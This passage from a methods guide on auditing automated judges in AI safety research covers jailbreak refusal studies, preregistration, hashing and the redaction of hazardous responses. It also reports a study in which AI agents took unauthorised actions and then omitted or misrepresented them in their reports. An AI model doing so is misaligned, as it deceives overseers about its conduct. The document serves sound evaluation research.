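The judge was also least accurate on WildJailbreak and HarmBench, the two of the seven collections that supplied the jailbreak prompts for the main results. Its accuracy was 0.840 and 0.844 on these, compared with 0.905 to 0.936 on the other five. In these two collections, human annotators agreed with only about 60% of the judge's non-refusal labels.

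#### The second audit

The second audit therefore drew 400 responses from only those two collections, about 16 for each data recipe, across all 150 models. The same two people labelled them without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa was 0.768 for refusal and 0.740 for the four classes. The two annotators settled the labels for 73 responses together.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusals according to the judge | 0.549 | 0.488 to 0.614 |
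| Non-refusals according to people | 0.297 | 0.237 to 0.357 |
| Judge's precision | 0.528 | 0.436 to 0.615 |
| Judge's recall | 0.977 | 0.956 to 0.994 |

Nearly half of the judge's positive labels were wrong, but it missed almost no true positives, so multiplying its positive rate by its precision is a reasonable correction. This gives 0.549 × 0.528 = 0.290, and including the misses would add only 0.007. The researchers estimated precision separately for each prompt collection (0.553 for WildJailbreak and 0.484 for HarmBench) and applied these estimates to the judge's labels on all 150 models. The correction lowered the average share of non-refusals from 0.528 (by coincidence equal to the overall precision) to 0.278.

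The judge's precision on HarmBench had been 0.602 in the first audit. Chance or the different mix of models could explain some of the drop. After the first audit, the researchers also added a line to the guide that counts a response as a refusal if it keeps the request's framing but leaves out its content. That change alone could have lowered the judge's measured precision.

The researchers also tested whether precision differed between data recipes and found no detectable difference (p = 0.321). With about 16 responses per recipe, this result is not very informative. Precision estimates for single recipes ranged from 0.01 to 0.89, a spread that chance alone could produce. The researchers say the test result is no evidence of equal error.

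#### What survived the correction

| Result on jailbreak prompts | Judge's labels | After the precision correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of non-refusals | 52.8% | 27.8% |
| Extra correlation between models from the same pretraining run | 0.173 | 0.168 |
| Variation in models' average rates due to the data recipe | 51% | 49% |
| Variation due to the pretraining run | 31% | 32% |
| Variation due to the safety training | 18% | 19% |

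The correction did not change the main conclusion that two models built on the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, while models from separate runs on the same data agreed less. It did change the absolute rate of non-refusals. As a measure of the models' vulnerability, the uncorrected 52.8% was off by a factor of almost two.

However, the form of the correction partly guaranteed that the results would survive it. Multiplying all of a model's rates by one number doesn't change their correlation with another model's rates, and using two numbers, one per prompt collection, changes it only slightly. The correction also couldn't change the study's ranking of attack templates, because they all came from HarmBench and so shared one factor. If the judge makes more errors on some templates than on others, the ranking could be wrong and this correction wouldn't show it.

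Models from the same pretraining run write very similar responses, so the judge may repeat a mistake across them and make the models look more alike than they are. To check this, the researchers had the same two annotators label a third set of 1,200 responses, from four models to 100 shared prompts. The extra correlation for models from the same run was 0.156 by the annotators' labels, with an interval of 0.036 to 0.294, and 0.203 by the judge's labels on the same responses.

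The effect therefore also appears in the human labels, at least in these four models. The judge may still have inflated it, because the interval for the difference between the judge's estimate (0.203) and the human estimate (0.156) runs from −0.060 to 0.157, and its upper end is as large as the human estimate itself. The companion finding, that changing the data recipe adds little, still depends on the judge because all four models came from one recipe.

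### An audit by condition in *The Agent Knew*

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) applied the same kind of check to a different judge. This judge read reports that AI agents had written after taking an unauthorised action, and labelled each report as candid, as omitting the action, or as misrepresenting it. The researchers compared these labels across experimental conditions, and worried that the judge might err more often under an intervention. An apparent change in false reports could then be due to a change in the judge's errors.

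They registered the audit's design before preparing the file. The design had five strata: the original reports, reports with activation steering towards honesty, reports without it, reports after a neutral request, and reports after an "evidence contract", an instruction to back every claim with evidence under four fixed headings. From each stratum they took up to 30 reports that the judge had called candid and up to 15 from each of the other two classes. They then shuffled the 235 reports.

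The file showed the task, the log of actions and the report, but not the model, the condition, the judge's label or the text of any intervention. A language model labelled the reports, so this was a blinded audit but not a human one.

| Stratum | "Candid" labels the audit rejected | "Misrepresented" labels it confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 10 of 19 | 13 of 15 |
| Without steering | 10 of 14 | 13 of 15 |
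| With steering | 3 of 27 | 10 of 15 |
| Neutral request | 10 of 24 | 11 of 15 |
| Evidence contract | 3 of 30 | 14 of 15 |

The judge's errors differed by condition, but in the opposite direction to what the researchers had feared. It wrongly passed reports as candid far more often without an intervention than with one. Most of these reports contained false claims, so the judge had understated how often the agents misreported in the comparison conditions.

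Correcting the labels made both effects larger. Steering lowered the share of false reports by 30 points according to the judge and by 39 points after correction, from 67% to 28%. The evidence contract raised the share by 6 points according to the judge and by 10 after correction. Error that differs by condition understated both effects here but exaggerated the benefit of a defence in the running example, so its direction is hard to guess in advance.

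Each stratum has only 14 to 30 "candid" reports. Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect, because the four headings of the evidence contract are visible in the report and some steered reports are noticeably garbled. A language model may also miss the same false claims as the judge, in which case the corrected figures are still too low. The large gap between 10 of 14 and 3 of 27 is good evidence that the error differed, but human annotators need to confirm the corrected effects of 39 and 10 points.

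### Errors in the human labels

Every correction so far treats the final human label as right. But people also miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones, so the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen formula applies to them as well as to a judge. Suppose 5% of the 1,920 judge-negatives with the system prompt are truly harmful, and that people miss 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. They would label 0.9 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%, or 6.4%, as harmful. The estimate would be 123 harmful responses instead of the true 96, because harmless responses are so common that the ones wrongly flagged outnumber the harmful ones missed.

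If annotators made errors at those rates in both conditions, the measured effect would be 0.88 times the true one (1 − 0.10 − 0.02), so a measured 21.2 points would mean a true effect of 24.1. If their error rates differed between conditions, for instance because the blinding had failed, the measured effect could be too large or too small. The interval of 15.8 to 26.6 points accounts only for sampling error.

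Human errors also distort the audit's estimate of the judge's accuracy. A perfect judge would appear to be 95% accurate if 5% of the human labels were wrong. Mistakes that the annotators share with the judge make it look more accurate than it is.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* illustrates how much human reference labels can depend on who produces them. In the 400-response audit, the two annotators disagreed 28 times over whether a response was a "refusal" or "harmless compliance". The annotator who had registered the study's predictions chose "refusal" in 27 of those cases, so the two almost certainly drew the line between these labels in different places.

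The same pattern appeared in the third set, in 145 of 152 disagreements of this type. One annotator labelled 322 of the 1,200 responses as harmless compliance, and the other labelled 114. Since harmless compliance counts as a non-refusal, the choice of annotator could greatly change the measured rate.

The two annotators then settled their disagreements in discussion, knowing who had given each label. In 214 cases the final label matched that of the annotator who had registered the predictions, in 102 it matched the other annotator's, and in 16 it matched neither. The annotator who registered the predictions may have been right more often. But two other people, equally careful, might have arrived at a human rate well above 30%, which would have made the judge look less prone to false alarms.

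The researchers could at least test whether their conclusion depended on which annotator's line between refusals and non-refusals they used. The extra correlation for models from the same pretraining run was 0.144 with one annotator's original labels alone and 0.124 with the other's, and both intervals exclude zero. The rate of non-refusals depends much more on where that line is drawn than this comparison does.

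Adjudicated labels can be wrong, so they are only a reference standard. The research group's 8.4% estimates the rate its annotators and adjudicator would have found if they had read all 2,000 responses with the system prompt under the same guide. It equals the true rate of harmful compliance only if their final labels are right or their mistakes cancel out after weighting. If one of the eight judge-negatives they labeled harmful was not harmful, the rate would fall to 7.6%. If they missed two harmful responses among the other 112, it would rise from 8.4% to 10.0%.

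## What to fix in advance and what to publish

The research group's estimate of 8.4% depends on choices about the sample, the guide and the adjudication that another careful group might have made differently. To show that it didn't make these choices after seeing the result, the group preregisters the audit by recording its choices in a dated public registry before anyone labels a response.

### Decisions to register

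| Decision | Entry in the group's plan |
|---|---|
| Sample and seed | 200 of 800 judge-positives and 200 of 3,200 judge-negatives, with the program and random seed that draw them |
| Guide | The version saved after the last pilot round |
| Hidden fields | Model, condition, judge's label, design weight and the other annotator's labels |
| Main agreement measure | Cohen's kappa on all 400 responses, with "uncertain" as a third label |
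| Adjudication | A blinded third person decides every disputed or uncertain item |
| Unresolved items | Report a range, counting them all as harmless and then all as harmful |
| A judge that does badly | The weighted human estimate is the main result in any case. If the judge's recall is below 70% in either condition, the group won't use it on new runs without another audit |

The group registers its plan after seeing the judge's rates of 36% and 4%. It should state this in the plan, because readers may otherwise assume that it designed the audit without knowing the rates.

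The last entry keeps the group from looking for a more favorable measure if the judge fails. The group should also specify there whether the 70% applies to the estimate or to its interval, because results from small audits often fall near a threshold. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a single label could have moved a model below the registered limit. The judge in the running example clearly fails, because its recall with the system prompt is 24%, with an approximate 95% interval of 12% to 41%.

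### What a time-stamped hash can prove

The plan contains the random seed, which the annotators mustn't see, so the group can't publish the whole plan yet. It can publish the plan's hash instead. The standard hash function, SHA-256, converts the file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different file with the same hash.

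1. Before labelling starts, the group posts the hashes of the plan, the guide, the sample list and the key file to a registry that records the date.
2. When the annotators return their files, it posts the hash of each one before comparing any labels.
3. After adjudication, it posts the hash of the final labels and only then opens the key file.
4. When the audit is over, it publishes the files. Anyone can compute their hashes again and compare them with the posted ones.

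If someone had changed even one of the 400 labels after the hash was posted, the file's hash would no longer match the posted one. The date has to come from an outside registry, because the group can set its own computer's clock to any date. The group also needs to archive the exact files it received, because opening a file in a spreadsheet program and saving it again can change the hash without changing a label.

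A matching hash proves that the file existed by that date and has not changed since, but not that the annotators were blind or that nobody had looked at the key file. A group could also register several plans and later reveal only the one that gave the best result, so the registry should list all of a group's entries publicly. Fayyazi and colleagues locked each confirmatory test with a hash before its data existed, and their public record includes the tests that failed.

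### Deviations from the plan

Zhu required a written record before any change to the study's automatic checks or statistics took effect, and published a list of deviations from the plan. These included dropping a second set of programming tasks and using a cutoff for treating a response as empty that Zhu had not set in advance. Zhu reports that moving the cutoff anywhere between 10 and 50 characters reclassified about ten samples and changed no conclusion, which is good evidence that the late choice did no harm.

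Some deviations need only a sentence of disclosure because they don't let knowledge of the result influence a label. Examples are replacing an annotator who withdraws before returning any labels, correcting a misspelt word in the guide, and reporting a second agreement coefficient beside the registered one.

Changing the guide after seeing the judge's accuracy can bias the labels, even if the annotators still work from blinded files. Suppose the group finds that the judge's precision without the system prompt is only 78% and decides that the guide was too strict about unfinished content. It loosens the rule and has the annotators label everything again. In that condition, 20 of the 40 judge-positives that annotators had labeled harmless now count as harmful. Precision rises to 89% and the harmful rate rises from 29.6% to 33.6%. If no labels change in the other condition, the measured effect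 of the prompt grows from 21.2 to 25.2 points. The annotators never learned the condition, but the person who rewrote the rule knew which change would make the judge look better.

Opening the key file to settle a disputed item also undoes the blinding, as does telling annotators how many harmful responses the judge found. Reporting either breach doesn't restore the blinding. The group should keep the labels it collected before the breach as its main result. If it believes a new rule is better, it can test the rule on a fresh sample with new annotators.

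### A specimen paragraph

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a survey of how researchers report human evaluation, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that a short passage can hold most of the essential details. For the running example, the passage could read as follows.

> Two models answered a harmful-request benchmark with and without a protective system prompt, giving 4,000 responses, 2,000 per condition. The judge labelled 800 harmful and 3,200 not harmful. A colleague who took no part in the labelling drew 200 responses at random from each of these two groups (design weights 4 and 16), removed the model, condition, judge's label and weight, and kept the key file. Two trained annotators independently labelled all 400 responses as harmful, not harmful or uncertain. Before adjudication, they gave the same label to 346 (Cohen's kappa 0.75, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.81). On the 354 responses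 to which both gave a definite label, kappa was 0.92 (0.87 to 0.96). A blinded adjudicator resolved all 60 responses that lacked an agreed definite label (14 disputed and 46 that at least one annotator had marked uncertain) and labelled 30 of them harmful. The final labels classed 160 of the 400 responses as harmful. After weighting, the harmful rate was 29.6% without the system prompt (26.5% to 32.7%) and 8.4% with it (4.0% to 12.8%), a difference of 21.2 points (15.8 to 26.6). The judge's labels gave rates of 36% without the prompt and 4% with it. Its recall was 95% without the prompt (82% to 99%) and 24% with it (12% to 41%). All intervals treat responses as independent and the final human labels as correct. There were no deviations from the registered plan.

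A real paper would also name the models and the judge's version, link to the plan, and report whether annotators could guess the condition. James recommends giving intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements, so the full table of the two annotators' labels belongs in an appendix.

It's easy to get numbers wrong in a summary like this. The example paragraph that Mei and colleagues wrote about their own survey gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Zhu reduced this risk by taking every experimental number in the paper from one file and checking that file against the run reports.

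### What to release

| File | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Labelling guide | Apply the same rules to other models |
| Each annotator's original labels | Recalculate agreement and see whether one annotator was stricter |
| Adjudicated labels | Compare them with a different rule for the 60 open items |
| Reasons for uncertainty | Find out which rules were unclear |
| Design weights | Estimate the rate for the full run (19.0%) instead of the sample (40%) |
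| Key file, after unblinding | Calculate harmful rates and the judge's errors in each condition |

The group should read the annotators' reasons for uncertainty before publishing them, because an annotator who explains why a synthesis was hard to judge may repeat a dangerous step. It should call the annotators A and B and leave out any background detail that could identify them.

The main release should include the original labels. Zhu's release contains the annotation protocols, but the raw label spreadsheets are in a separate repository, so a reader with only the release can't recalculate the agreement between annotators.

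### Sharing labels for hazardous responses

The group can publish labels for all 400 responses without publishing all the text. Most plain refusals are safe to publish. Someone who knows the topic needs to check the other responses first, including those labeled "not harmful", since even incomplete keylogger code may be useful to someone.

Redaction replaces the dangerous details and leaves the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives an example in which markers replace the name of a pathogen and the steps of a protocol. The markers state how many steps are missing and roughly how long they were. Readers can see what kind of answer the model gave, but the label often depends on the missing details, and in those cases readers can't check whether it was right.

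With controlled access, a few outside researchers can read the full text, for example on a secure computer and under a signed agreement. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the published report. The statement would be more useful for an audit if the body also labelled a random sample of the withheld responses, without seeing the group's labels, and reported how often its labels matched theirs.

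The group can also publish a hash of each withheld response, so that anyone who later gets access can confirm they are reading the text the annotators read. But as with hashed file names, someone who can guess the text can check the guess by hashing it. Adding a long random string to each response before hashing prevents this, as long as the group stores the string with the restricted text.

### Existing reporting guidance

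The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011 for medical research, are the closest checklist for the labelling in a blinded audit of a judge, though no single checklist covers the whole audit. According to *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, they also help with planning, because researchers need to decide who the raters will be and how to analyse the ratings before they start.

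Shimorina and Belz introduced a datasheet for human evaluations in natural-language processing in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021). Each sheet describes one experiment in which people assess the outputs of comparable systems. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which lists 20 of the sheet's questions, notes that researchers can fill in most of the sheet before the study. The sheet can therefore also serve as a draft of the registered plan.

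| Guidance | What it asks for | What an auditor must add |
|---|---|---|
| GRRAS | Sampling method, number of raters, blinding, independence, agreement with its uncertainty | How the final label was decided, the judge's errors, the corrected rate |
| The 20 datasheet questions | How outputs were selected, who the evaluators are, their training, what they see | Explicit entries for blinding, agreement and adjudication |
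| STREAM | Whether grading was blind, graders per item, adjudication, agreement, any check of an automated grader | How the checked responses were sampled, design weights, the judge's errors by condition |

*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) identifies the first of the gaps in GRRAS and recommends adding an item on how researchers establish the reference diagnosis, which in an audit is the adjudicated label. In that study, three experts diagnosed biopsies independently and then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. GRRAS is being revised, but the revision may not add anything about automated judges, because the literature review behind it excludes methods that address only automated systems (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026, *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*).

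STREAM has 28 criteria and is the most relevant to AI evaluation, but an auditor could meet its grading criteria and still hide a biased grader. One of its model answers compares an automated grader with experts on a random 10% of responses and reports a rank correlation of about 0.8. A rank correlation shows whether the grader puts responses in the same order as the experts, so it would be perfect even if the grader scored every response two points higher than they did. Another model answer excludes the 7% of questions on which graders couldn't agree, without showing how much those questions could have changed the result. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation.

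### How often papers report these details

Two surveys from June 2026 suggest that many papers leave out basic information about human labels. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers on long-form text generation from computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, including 26 on safety and jailbreaking. They checked each for 20 details that help others repeat a human evaluation.

| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
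|---|---|
| Number of responses labelled | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How disagreements were resolved | About 30% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Among papers that mentioned more than one annotator, only 51% gave an agreement figure. No paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so the share of papers with adequate reporting is probably lower. They found that reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human labels to test automated judges.

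*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered more papers but used a language model to extract the details. The 1,603 papers, from 2018 to 2025, described 2,667 annotation tasks. Only 34.1% of the tasks had published guidelines, and only 18.7% had information about annotator training. Agreement figures and details of adjudication were also often missing. On a test set of 41 papers, the model agreed with the final human labels about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.9% against 79.2%), so the overall pattern is fairly reliable, but individual entries may be wrong.

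Kunilovskaya and colleagues also looked at whether a checklist improves reporting. A major group of conferences introduced a responsible research checklist in 2022. Reporting was already improving before then, and it kept improving afterwards, but more slowly and with no clear jump at the time of the change. Throughout the period, researchers who used human labels to evaluate models reported less about their methods than those who used them to build datasets.
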